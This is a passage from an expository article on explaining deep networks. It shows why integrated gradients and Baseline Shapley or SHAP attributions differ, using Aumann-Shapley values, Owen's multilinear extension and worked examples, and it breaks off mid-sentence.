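# Aumann-Shapley and Shapley values for explaining deep networks: why integrated gradients and SHAP differ, and what the difference means

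## What do Shapley values and integrated gradients measure?

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the features of that input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, or the entries on a loan application. Integrated gradients and SHAP are two of the best-known methods. Both go back to the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP estimates Shapley values proper, in which a feature is either wholly present or wholly absent. Integrated gradients computes the Aumann-Shapley value, a later extension to games with infinitely many tiny players, in which all features change together in small steps.

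### The attribution problem

Let $f$ be the function that a trained network computes, with $n$ numerical features going in and a single number coming out, such as the score for the class "dog". The explained input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the one whose prediction somebody wants to understand. The baseline $x'$ is a second input that serves as the standard of comparison. An attribution is a number $a_i$ for each feature, its share of the change $f(x) - f(x')$. A method satisfies completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, if the shares always add up to the whole change:

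$$a_1 + \dots + a_n = f(x) - f(x').$$

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The paper uses an all-black image as the baseline for image networks and the all-zero embedding for text networks (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). Changing the baseline changes the quantity to be divided, so a comparison of two methods is only informative if both use the same baseline.

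For a linear function $f(x) = b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$, feature $i$ clearly accounts for $b_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Replacing $b_i$ with the partial derivative, the natural extension to other functions, fails because the shares need not add up to the change in $f$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the product of the quantity, the foreign price and the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by the derivative at the final values gives shares of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, while the actual increase is 86.

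The opposite error is also possible. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a network with one input that computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 2, the derivative at the explained input is zero, so the only feature gets no credit, even though it produced the entire change in output.

The purchasing example also involves interactions, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another. The effect of a price rise, for instance, depends on how much the firm buys and at what exchange rate. This difficulty matters most for comparing attribution methods. Part of the 86 comes from several variables changing at once, and no measurement of the function can determine how much of that part to attribute to each variable, so dividing it requires a rule.

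### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a finite set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players. Each subset is called a coalition, and $v(S)$ is its worth, meaning what its members can obtain together. When player $i$ joins $S$, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the Shapley value as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

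"At random" has an exact meaning here. The players arrive one at a time, all $n!$ orders of arrival are equally likely, and each player gets whatever the arrival adds. If $P_i^R$ stands for the players ahead of $i$ in the order $R$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right].$$

Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$. Collecting them turns the sum over orders into a sum over coalitions:

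$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

The fraction is the proportion of player orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The players before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and those after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. In a three-player game, joining the empty coalition has weight 1/3, joining each of the other two players alone has weight 1/6, and joining both together has weight 1/3.

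The case for this particular average rests on four properties, or axioms:

- Completeness: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of the values in those two.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

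The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms. Shapley's own list was shorter. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives a version of it in which a single efficiency axiom covers both completeness and dummy.

### Baseline Shapley

To apply the rule to a network, we treat the input features as the players. The worth of a coalition $S$ is then the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. But a network that takes 10,000 pixels has no output for 6,000 of them, so we have to choose a rule that defines one. This rule is called the value function. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard it as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

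The simplest choice sets absent features to their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting method Baseline Shapley. Its value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

the model's output on a hybrid input, which takes the features in $S$ from the explained input and the rest from the baseline. Geometrically, $x$ and $x'$ are opposite corners of a box, and the hybrid inputs are its other corners. With $n$ features that all differ, the box has $2^n$ corners, and Baseline Shapley depends on the model only through its outputs there. Since $v(\varnothing) = f(x')$ and $v(N) = f(x)$, completeness for the game is the same thing as completeness for the attribution.

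Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,1)$. The output at the four corners is $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(1,0) = 1$, $f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 2$, so there is a change of 2 to divide. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 1$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 2$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
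| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The term $x_1$ contributes 1 in either order, and all of it is credited to the first feature. The product $x_1x_2$ is an interaction. It is zero until both features are present, so each order credits it to the feature added last. Averaging over the orders splits it evenly between the two features.

The same procedure makes the firm's accounts add up. Over the eight corners of the purchasing problem, Baseline Shapley assigns about 8.6 to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

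### From small shareholders to telephone bills

Shapley's formula assumes that the players can be listed and put in order. In the 1960s, economists wanted to study situations where this assumption doesn't fit. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives the examples of a corporation with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones, and a large population of consumers facing a handful of firms. No single minor stockholder matters, but together they may decide the vote. A continuum of players is a convenient model of such a crowd, just as a continuous fluid is of molecules. But in a continuum each individual's contribution is zero, and there is no finite list of orders to average over.

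Kannai (1966), in *Values of games with a continuum of players*, defined a value for some of these games as a limit of the values of finite games. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, instead started from axioms and derived an explicit formula for one class of games. A game is non-atomic if no individual player has any special significance. Their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, is the usual reference for the theory.

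The formula is easiest to understand with a very large finite crowd. If a million small shareholders line up in random order, the first 30 percent are almost a perfect sample of the whole: they include about 30 percent of the pensioners, about 30 percent of the speculators, and about 30 percent of any other reasonably large group. The makeup of the coalition that a shareholder joins therefore depends, to a close approximation, only on the fraction $t$ of the crowd already in it. Every $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the shareholder's value is the average, over $t$, of what one more such person adds to a sample containing a fraction $t$ of the crowd.

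Neyman states the finite version precisely. Suppose each player brings a small bundle $w_i$ of several resources, all the bundles together make up one unit of each resource, and a coalition's worth is a continuously differentiable function $g$ of its members' total, with $g = 0$ when the total is nothing. As the largest bundle shrinks, the Shapley value of player $i$ approaches

$$\int_0^1 g_{w_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt,$$

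where $g_{w_i}$ is the rate at which $g$ grows in the direction $w_i$. The error is small even in proportion to the size of the bundle. The integral visits only points at which every resource is present in the same proportion, the diagonal of the box, and game theorists accordingly call it the diagonal formula.

The Aumann-Shapley value was first put to practical use in telephone billing. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, considered an institution that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the full cost from many small users at fair rates. They treated the problem as a non-atomic game and set the rates according to its value. Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal billing, according to Samet and Tauman (1982), *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

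Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain how a game about players becomes a rule about goods. A producer makes several types of corn, in quantities $a = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$, at a total cost $F(a)$. Pile all the corn into one heap and let every speck of it be a player. The worth of a part of the heap is what that part alone would cost to produce. The value of one unit of type $m$ is then its price:

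$$P_m = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_m}(ta)\, dt.$$

The Aumann-Shapley price of a good is its average marginal cost as output grows from zero to $a$, with the mix of goods held constant. When goods come in whole units, the price can be defined without calculus. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) describes the prices as Shapley values of a game in which each unit of each good is a separate player. A customer pays the sum of the prices of the units they consume.

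In 1982 Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, showed that the same prices follow from axioms about costs and quantities, without any game. Samet and Tauman then explained why the average along the line must be uniform. Four of the axioms, on matters such as units of measurement and non-negative prices, allow any weighted average of marginal costs along the line from zero to $a$. Putting all the weight on the end point gives ordinary marginal-cost pricing. Adding the requirement that revenue equal cost leaves only the uniform average. End-point marginal prices can violate this requirement. In a small shipping problem that Samet and colleagues describe, they would collect 40,100 for a total cost of 20,300, the same kind of mismatch as the firm's 130.5.

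### Integrated gradients

A cost function and a trained network are both functions of several variables, and the total can be divided among those variables. In cost sharing, production starts at zero and costs never fall as production rises. Sun and Sundararajan removed both restrictions, so the variables can move between any two points and a share can be negative. They compared the Aumann-Shapley method with the Shapley-Shubik method, which is the cost-sharing name for Baseline Shapley. Shapley-Shubik changes each variable from its starting value to its final value in one step, then averages each variable's effect over all orders in which the variables can change.

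Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brought the Aumann-Shapley formula to deep networks in 2017 under the name integrated gradients. For feature $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained. If the baseline is black, the points in between are dimmed copies of the picture. At each point, the partial derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in pixel $i$. Integrated gradients multiplies the average of these derivatives by the change in the pixel's value from baseline to input. With a baseline of zero, this is the Aumann-Shapley price times the quantity, which is a customer's bill.

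Completeness follows from the chain rule. A small step $d\alpha$ along the line changes the output by

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

which is already a sum with one term for each feature. Adding up the steps gives $f(x) - f(x')$ on one side and the sum of the attributions on the other. In the one-input network that defeated the plain gradient, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the distance travelled is 2, and the feature gets the full credit of 1.

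A computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the average within 5 percent of the integral, though a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in the output and to use more points if they do not. The model must have derivatives at almost every point. Networks built from standard components meet this requirement, but Sundararajan and Najmi note that ensembles of decision trees do not qualify. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued in their 2017 paper that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. That claim met counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) replaced it with new theorems in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution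 Method*.

Now return to $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The partial derivatives are $1 + x_2$ and $x_1$, and on the straight line both variables equal $\alpha$. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5.$$

These values are the same as Baseline Shapley's. The first feature again gets all the credit for the term $x_1$, and the two features again split the credit for the product evenly, but for a different reason. The two features are always equal along the line, so each contributes half of the product's growth at every step. Integrated gradients also gives exactly the same attributions as Baseline Shapley in the purchasing problem, about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

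### SHAP and the gap

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP values are Shapley values with a statistical value function, in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given that the features in $S$ have the values they have in the explained input. They divide the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction, without using a single baseline input. Exact computation is rarely feasible because the number of coalitions doubles with every feature, so in practice SHAP is a family of estimators. One estimator samples the orders in which features are added. Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together with a weighted linear regression on the outputs for different coalitions, and Deep SHAP combines Shapley values for the small components of a network into approximate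 values for the whole. Most of these estimators also simplify the expectation, for instance by treating the features as independent. If absent features are further simplified to their averages, the value function becomes that of Baseline Shapley with the average input as the baseline.

A SHAP chart and an integrated-gradients chart for the same prediction may therefore disagree because of the reference they use, the treatment of absent features or the error of an estimator, and none of these has to do with Shapley's rule as against Aumann and Shapley's. Baseline Shapley takes the same three ingredients as integrated gradients, the model $f$, the explained input $x$ and the baseline $x'$, and nothing else. With the ingredients held fixed, whatever difference remains is a difference between the two values. Call it the gap:

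$$\mathrm{gap}_i = \mathrm{IG}_i - \mathrm{BS}_i,$$

where $\mathrm{BS}_i$ is the Baseline Shapley attribution. Both methods satisfy completeness, so the gaps of all the features sum to zero, and any excess on one feature is a shortfall on others.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree exactly in both worked examples, which is surprising because they use different information about the function. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, Baseline Shapley used the outputs at the four corners of a square, while integrated gradients used the slopes along its diagonal, which touches only two of those corners. A network could behave in almost any way along that diagonal without changing its outputs at the corners. The methods do not always agree, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of two variables for which they return different shares. They remark that it is "somewhat subjective" which to prefer.

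## How are the two values related mathematically?

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two values on the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(5,1)$. The output rises from 0 to $6^3 = 216$. Baseline Shapley assigns 170 of this to the first feature and 46 to the second, while integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36. There are three exact ways to get from one pair to the other: changing the route between the two inputs, changing the function, or changing the players.

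It helps to measure every feature on the same scale. Let $t_i$ be the fraction of the way that feature $i$ has moved from its baseline value to its explained value, and let

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = f\big(x'_1 + t_1(x_1 - x'_1),\ \dots,\ x'_n + t_n(x_n - x'_n)\big).$$

This is the same model in unit coordinates. The box between the two inputs becomes a cube with sides of length 1, the baseline sits at $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the explained input at $(1, \dots, 1)$. By the chain rule, $\partial F/\partial t_i$ equals $(x_i - x'_i)$ times $\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the formula for integrated gradients loses its leading factor:

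$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt.$$

For the cubic, $F(t_1, t_2) = (5t_1 + t_2)^3$.

### Edges and diagonal

Suppose the input travels from baseline to explained input along some route $\gamma(s)$, with $s$ running from 0 to 1 and no feature ever turning back. At each instant the output changes by a sum of terms, one per feature. Crediting each feature with its own term gives

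$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(\gamma(s))\, \gamma_i'(s)\, ds.$$

At every instant the terms add up to the change in output, so the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ whatever the route. Sun and Sundararajan note that the attributions depend only on the set of points on the route, not on the speed of travel. They also quote a theorem from the cost-sharing literature that every rule satisfying linearity and dummy divides the cost along a route of this kind or averages over several of them, which implies that this family is very large.

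Integrated gradients follows the diagonal of the cube, $\gamma(s) = (s, \dots, s)$, while Baseline Shapley follows the edges. With two features, if $x_1$ arrives first, the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$. Only $t_1$ changes on the first edge, so the first feature gets all the credit for that edge. The integral is that feature's marginal contribution, the output at the end of the edge minus the output at the start. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, point out that this is why Shapley values need no gradients even though they are path integrals. Each of the $n!$ orders of arrival gives one path, and Baseline Shapley averages the attributions over all $n!$ paths.

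In the cubic, $x_1$ gets $5^3 = 125$ on the route that changes it first, and $x_2$ gets the remaining $216 - 125 = 91$. On the route that changes $x_2$ first, $x_2$ gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 215. On the diagonal, both partial derivatives of $f$ equal $3(x_1 + x_2)^2 = 108t^2$ at the point $(5t, t)$. Their average from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ is 36, and multiplying by the distances 5 and 1 gives 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$.

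| Route | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, $x_1$ first | 125 | 91 |
| Edges, $x_2$ first | 215 | 1 |
| Average of the two (Baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| Diagonal (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^{n-1}$ edges along which feature $i$ changes, one for each coalition $S$ of the other features. The Shapley formula weights $S$ by the share of the $n!$ routes that use the edge from $S$ to $S \cup \{i\}$. With ten features there are 3,628,800 routes but only 5,120 edges in total, so most routes share most of their edges with others.

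The diagonal is the average of the edge routes. If the input moves along each edge route at constant speed, then after a fraction $s$ of the way its average position over all $n!$ routes is $(s, \dots, s)$. Integrated gradients divides the credit once, along this average route, while baseline Shapley divides it along every edge route and averages the results.

### Owen's diagonal formula

It is also possible to keep the diagonal for both values and change the function. In *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, Owen (1972) extended a game from the corners of the cube to its interior. The extension is linear in each variable separately and matches the game at every corner. With the value function of Baseline Shapley, where $v(S)$ is the model's output on a hybrid input, it is

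$$\tilde F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} t_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - t_i).$$

At any corner, one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0, so $\tilde F$ equals the model's output there. Along an edge, it changes linearly from one corner value to the other. No other function that is linear in each variable has the same corner values, because the corner values determine it along the edges, the edges determine it on the faces, and so on into the interior. With two features, this is bilinear interpolation, a standard way to enlarge digital images.

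Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, interpret $\tilde F$ probabilistically. Suppose each feature $i$ independently takes its value in the input being explained with probability $t_i$, and its baseline value otherwise. Then $\tilde F(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ is the model's average output on the resulting random input.

For the cubic, the corner outputs are 0, 125, 1 and 216, so

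$$\tilde F(t_1, t_2) = 125\,t_1(1 - t_2) + t_2(1 - t_1) + 216\,t_1t_2 = 125t_1 + t_2 + 90t_1t_2.$$

Owen's theorem says that the Shapley value is the integral of the gradient of this extension along the diagonal:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde F}{\partial t_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt.$$

To prove it, single out feature $i$ and group the corners into pairs that differ only in that feature. The two terms in a pair share every factor except the one for $i$:

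$$\tilde F = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \ \prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{\substack{j \notin S \\ j \neq i}} (1 - t_j)\, \Big[(1 - t_i)\,v(S) + t_i\,v(S \cup \{i\})\Big].$$

Only the bracket depends on $t_i$, and its derivative is the marginal contribution $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. On the diagonal, every $t_j$ equals $t$. If $S$ has $s$ members, the product in front then has $s$ factors of $t$ and $n-1-s$ factors of $1-t$. The derivative is therefore a sum over all coalitions $S$ that do not contain $i$:

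$$\frac{\partial \tilde F}{\partial t_i}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]\; t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}.$$

This is the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ when every other feature is present with probability $t$. Integrating over $t$ must now turn $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$ into the Shapley weight. Write $k = n-1-s$. As long as $k$ is at least 1, integration by parts gives

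$$\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^k\, dt = \frac{k}{s+1}\int_0^1 t^{s+1}(1-t)^{k-1}\, dt.$$

Each repetition moves one power from $1-t$ to $t$. After $k$ repetitions no factor of $1-t$ remains, and the integral is

$$\frac{k!}{(s+1)(s+2)\cdots(s+k)} \int_0^1 t^{s+k}\, dt = \frac{s!\,k!}{(s+k+1)!} = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!},$$

which is the Shapley weight. With three features, the integrals of $(1-t)^2$, $t(1-t)$ and $t^2$ are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the weights for joining a coalition of none, one or two others.

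Owen's formula can also be explained without calculus. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as Shapley's rule requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others is already there with probability $t$, and averaging the expected contribution of $i$ over $t$ gives Owen's formula. In the large crowd of small shareholders, the coalition at time $t$ was almost a perfect sample, but with only a few players its makeup varies by chance, so the formula averages over the possible coalitions.

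Owen's formula still takes a lot of computation to evaluate exactly when there are many features, because the sum at each $t$ runs over $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, but it suggests ways to estimate Shapley values. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) step through a grid of probabilities, draw random coalitions at each one and record how much each feature adds. On two datasets, their estimates varied less than those from sampling random feature orders. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) use only 11 or 21 grid points. They compute the two end points exactly, since the coalition is always empty at $t = 0$ and always contains all the other features at $t = 1$.

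For the comparison with integrated gradients, what matters is the form of Owen's integral. It is the integrated-gradients formula with $\tilde F$ in place of $F$, or in the words of cost sharing, as Sun and Sundararajan describe it, the Aumann-Shapley method applied to Owen's function. Hence

$$\mathrm{BS}_i(F) = \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde F).$$

Baseline Shapley is integrated gradients applied to the corner interpolation of the model. For the cubic, the partial derivatives of $\tilde F$ are $125 + 90t_2$ and $1 + 90t_1$. Their averages along the diagonal are $125 + 45 = 170$ and $1 + 45 = 46$, as before.

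The first feature adds 125 on its own and the second adds 1, so the remaining $216 - 125 - 1 = 90$ appears only when both are present. Game theorists call these three amounts Harsanyi dividends. Any corner interpolation can be written as a sum of products of different variables, with its dividends as coefficients. Along the diagonal, a product of $k$ variables has derivative $t^{k-1}$ with respect to each of them, which integrates to $1/k$ from 0 to 1. Baseline Shapley therefore gives each feature what it adds alone, plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

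### The gap is an attribution too

Integrated gradients is linear in the function, so subtracting one attribution from the other is the same as attributing the difference between the two functions:

$$\mathrm{gap}_i = \mathrm{IG}_i(F) - \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde F) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F - \tilde F).$$

The function $F - \tilde F$ is the error of the corner interpolation. It is zero at every corner, including the baseline and the explained input, so its attributions sum to zero and the gaps between the two methods only move credit between features. The identity also explains why the two methods agreed on $x_1 + x_1x_2$ and on the purchasing problem. Both functions are linear in each variable, so each equals its corner interpolation and there is no error to attribute.

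For the cubic, the error is $(5t_1 + t_2)^3 - 125t_1 - t_2 - 90t_1t_2$. On the diagonal, its partial derivatives are $540t^2 - 90t - 125$ and $108t^2 - 90t - 1$, and so

$$\mathrm{gap}_1 = 180 - 45 - 125 = 10, \qquad \mathrm{gap}_2 = 36 - 45 - 1 = -10.$$

The two functions can differ greatly between the corners. Halfway along the diagonal, the input is $(2.5, 0.5)$ and the model's output is $3^3 = 27$. The corner interpolation at the same point is the average of 0, 125, 1 and 216, which is 85.5. For an image with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses the image at half brightness at this halfway point, while Owen's formula averages over images in which about half the pixels, chosen at random, have their full brightness and the rest are black.

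The corner outputs do not limit how far integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can differ. Adding $600\,t_1(1-t_1)\,t_2$ to the cubic leaves every corner output unchanged, because the extra term is zero whenever $t_1$ is 0 or 1, so Baseline Shapley stays at 170 and 46. Integrated gradients moves from 180 and 36 to 80 and 136, which reverses the ranking of the two features. A larger coefficient would move more credit. The Baseline Shapley values of an arbitrary function therefore determine only the total of its integrated gradients. Bounding the gap requires more information about how the model behaves inside the box.

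### Cutting features into small pieces

The third relation keeps the same function but splits each feature into several players. The move of each feature from its baseline value to its explained value is divided into $m$ equal steps, and each step is a player. A coalition that contains $k_1$ steps of the first feature, $k_2$ of the second and so on is worth $F(k_1/m, \dots, k_n/m)$, so only the number of steps from each feature matters, not which ones. In this game of $nm$ players, each feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its $m$ steps.

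With $m = 1$, each feature is a single player, and the result is Baseline Shapley. With $m = 2$, the cubic has four players. Two are steps that each raise $x_1$ by 2.5, and two are steps that each raise $x_2$ by 0.5. Each order of arrival traces a walk along the lines of a grid inside the box. Swapping two steps of the same feature does not change the walk, so the 24 orders trace six different walks, all equally likely. In the table below, "1" stands for a step of $x_1$ and "2" for a step of $x_2$.

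| Walk | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 125 | 91 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 155 | 61 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 188.75 | 27.25 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 166.25 | 49.75 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 200 | 16 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 215 | 1 |
| Average | 175 | 41 |

In the second walk, for example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ goes from 0 to 2.5, 3, 5.5 and 6, so its cube goes from 0 to 15.625, 27, 166.375 and 216. The first and third moves change the first feature, and they add 15.625 and 139.375, for a total of 155.

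The two edge routes are still the first and last rows of the table, but each now has a weight of 1/6 instead of 1/2. With $m = 10$, they are two of 184,756 walks. Sun and Sundararajan, as well as Sundararajan and Najmi, use this picture to explain that the two values are related because the random walks concentrate around the diagonal as the grid becomes finer.

We can make this precise by applying Owen's formula to the game with $nm$ players, so that each step is present with probability $t$. The fraction of a feature's steps that are present then has mean $t$ and standard deviation at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is 0.05 for 100 steps and 0.005 for 10,000. Adding one more step of feature $i$ raises $t_i$ by $1/m$, so by the mean value theorem it changes $F$ by $1/m$ times the value of $\partial F/\partial t_i$ at some point along that step. Summing over the feature's $m$ steps cancels the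 factor $1/m$. As $m$ grows, the point approaches $(t, \dots, t)$, so if the derivative is continuous, its value there approaches $\partial F/\partial t_i(t, \dots, t)$. Averaging over $t$ gives integrated gradients.

The cubic is simple enough to work out for every $m$. Expanded, it is

$$F = 125t_1^3 + 75t_1^2t_2 + 15t_1t_2^2 + t_2^3.$$

The two cubes involve one feature each, so for any $m$ they give 125 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. In the other two terms, the random fractions replace $t_i^2$ with its average, $t_i^2 + t_i(1-t_i)/m$. Integrating along the diagonal, the term with $t_1^2t_2$ gives the first feature $50 - 12.5/m$, and the term with $t_1t_2^2$ gives it $5 + 2.5/m$. The totals are

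$$180 - \frac{10}{m} \quad \text{for } x_1, \qquad 36 + \frac{10}{m} \quad \text{for } x_2.$$

One step per feature gives 170 and 46, two give 175 and 41, ten give 179 and 37, and the limit is 180 and 36. Every finite number of steps $m$ defines a usable attribution method between the two values. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) builds one on a grid of this kind.

### What the limit requires

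The limit is a case of what Aumann and Shapley call the asymptotic value. To define it for a game with a continuum of players, we sort the players into finitely many groups and compute the Shapley values with each group as a single player. We then repeatedly divide the groups into smaller ones. If the values converge to the same limit however we divide the groups, that limit is the asymptotic value. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) states that the asymptotic value exists and equals the diagonal integral if the worth of a coalition is a function of finitely many quantities, each spread over the players so that no single player holds a noticeable amount, and this function has continuous partial derivatives.

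This applies to a model if each feature is treated as a heap of sand in which every grain is a player. A coalition that holds a fraction $t_i$ of each heap is worth $F(t_1, \dots, t_n) - F(0, \dots, 0)$. The players can be divided by splitting every heap into 2, 4, 8 and more equal parts, and continuous partial derivatives of $f$ throughout the box guarantee that the limit exists. The grains don't have to correspond to anything real in an image or a loan application. As Sarpong and Commey put it, the baseline and the straight line take the place of the game's population model.

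The features need not be split into equally many parts, but the parts of every feature must keep shrinking. If the first feature of the cubic is split ever more finely while the second remains a single player, the attributions approach 182.5 and 33.5. Neither lies between that feature's Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values.

Many networks do not meet the condition as stated, because they contain rectified linear units, which compute $\max(0, z)$ and have a kink at zero. The limit is usually still integrated gradients. The slopes of such a network are bounded, and if the diagonal crosses kinks only at isolated points, the derivatives are continuous around all its other points. The isolated points do not affect the integral.

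Jumps in the output are a more serious problem. Suppose a model's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold between the baseline and the input. The Shapley values add up to 1 however finely we divide the features. Integrated gradients gives every feature zero, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Stiller and colleagues found that all their integrated gradients attributions were exactly zero when they explained yes-or-no outcomes of physical simulations.

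The limit can also fail to exist for a continuous function if the diagonal runs along a kink. Take $\min(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. All three variables are equal along the diagonal, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on it. If every feature has the same number of steps, each gets 1/3 by symmetry for every $m$. If the first feature is instead cut much more finely than the other two, the fraction of its steps completed stays very close to $t$, while the fractions for the other two fluctuate above and below $t$. A step of the first feature raises the minimum only when both of the others are above it, which happens about a quarter of the time, so its share tends to 1/4 and the other two shares tend to 3/8 each. The limit depends on how the features are cut, so this function has no asymptotic value.

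Economists call the same function a glove market, in which each player owns one kind of glove and only complete sets can be sold. *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) extends the diagonal formula to define a value for such markets and for majority votes. Stiller and colleagues note that a non-differentiable model of this sort may have a value that is not the limit of finite Shapley values, so anyone who relies on the limit has to check that it holds.

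## When do they agree, and what makes them differ?

The two methods differ by the attribution of the interpolation error $F - \tilde F$, so they agree whenever that attribution is zero for every feature. A multilinear model (linear in each variable separately), such as the one in the purchasing problem, has no interpolation error. An additive model, which is a sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$ of functions of one feature each, can have a large error, because each $f_i$ may curve between its two end values. But this error is also a sum of one-feature functions, each of which is zero at both ends, so its attribution to every feature is still zero. Both methods are linear in the function, so they also agree on the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one.

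Sun and Sundararajan proved that there are no other cases. For a smooth function $f$, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley coincide for every baseline and every explained input if and only if $f$ is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear function. They also give an equivalent test:

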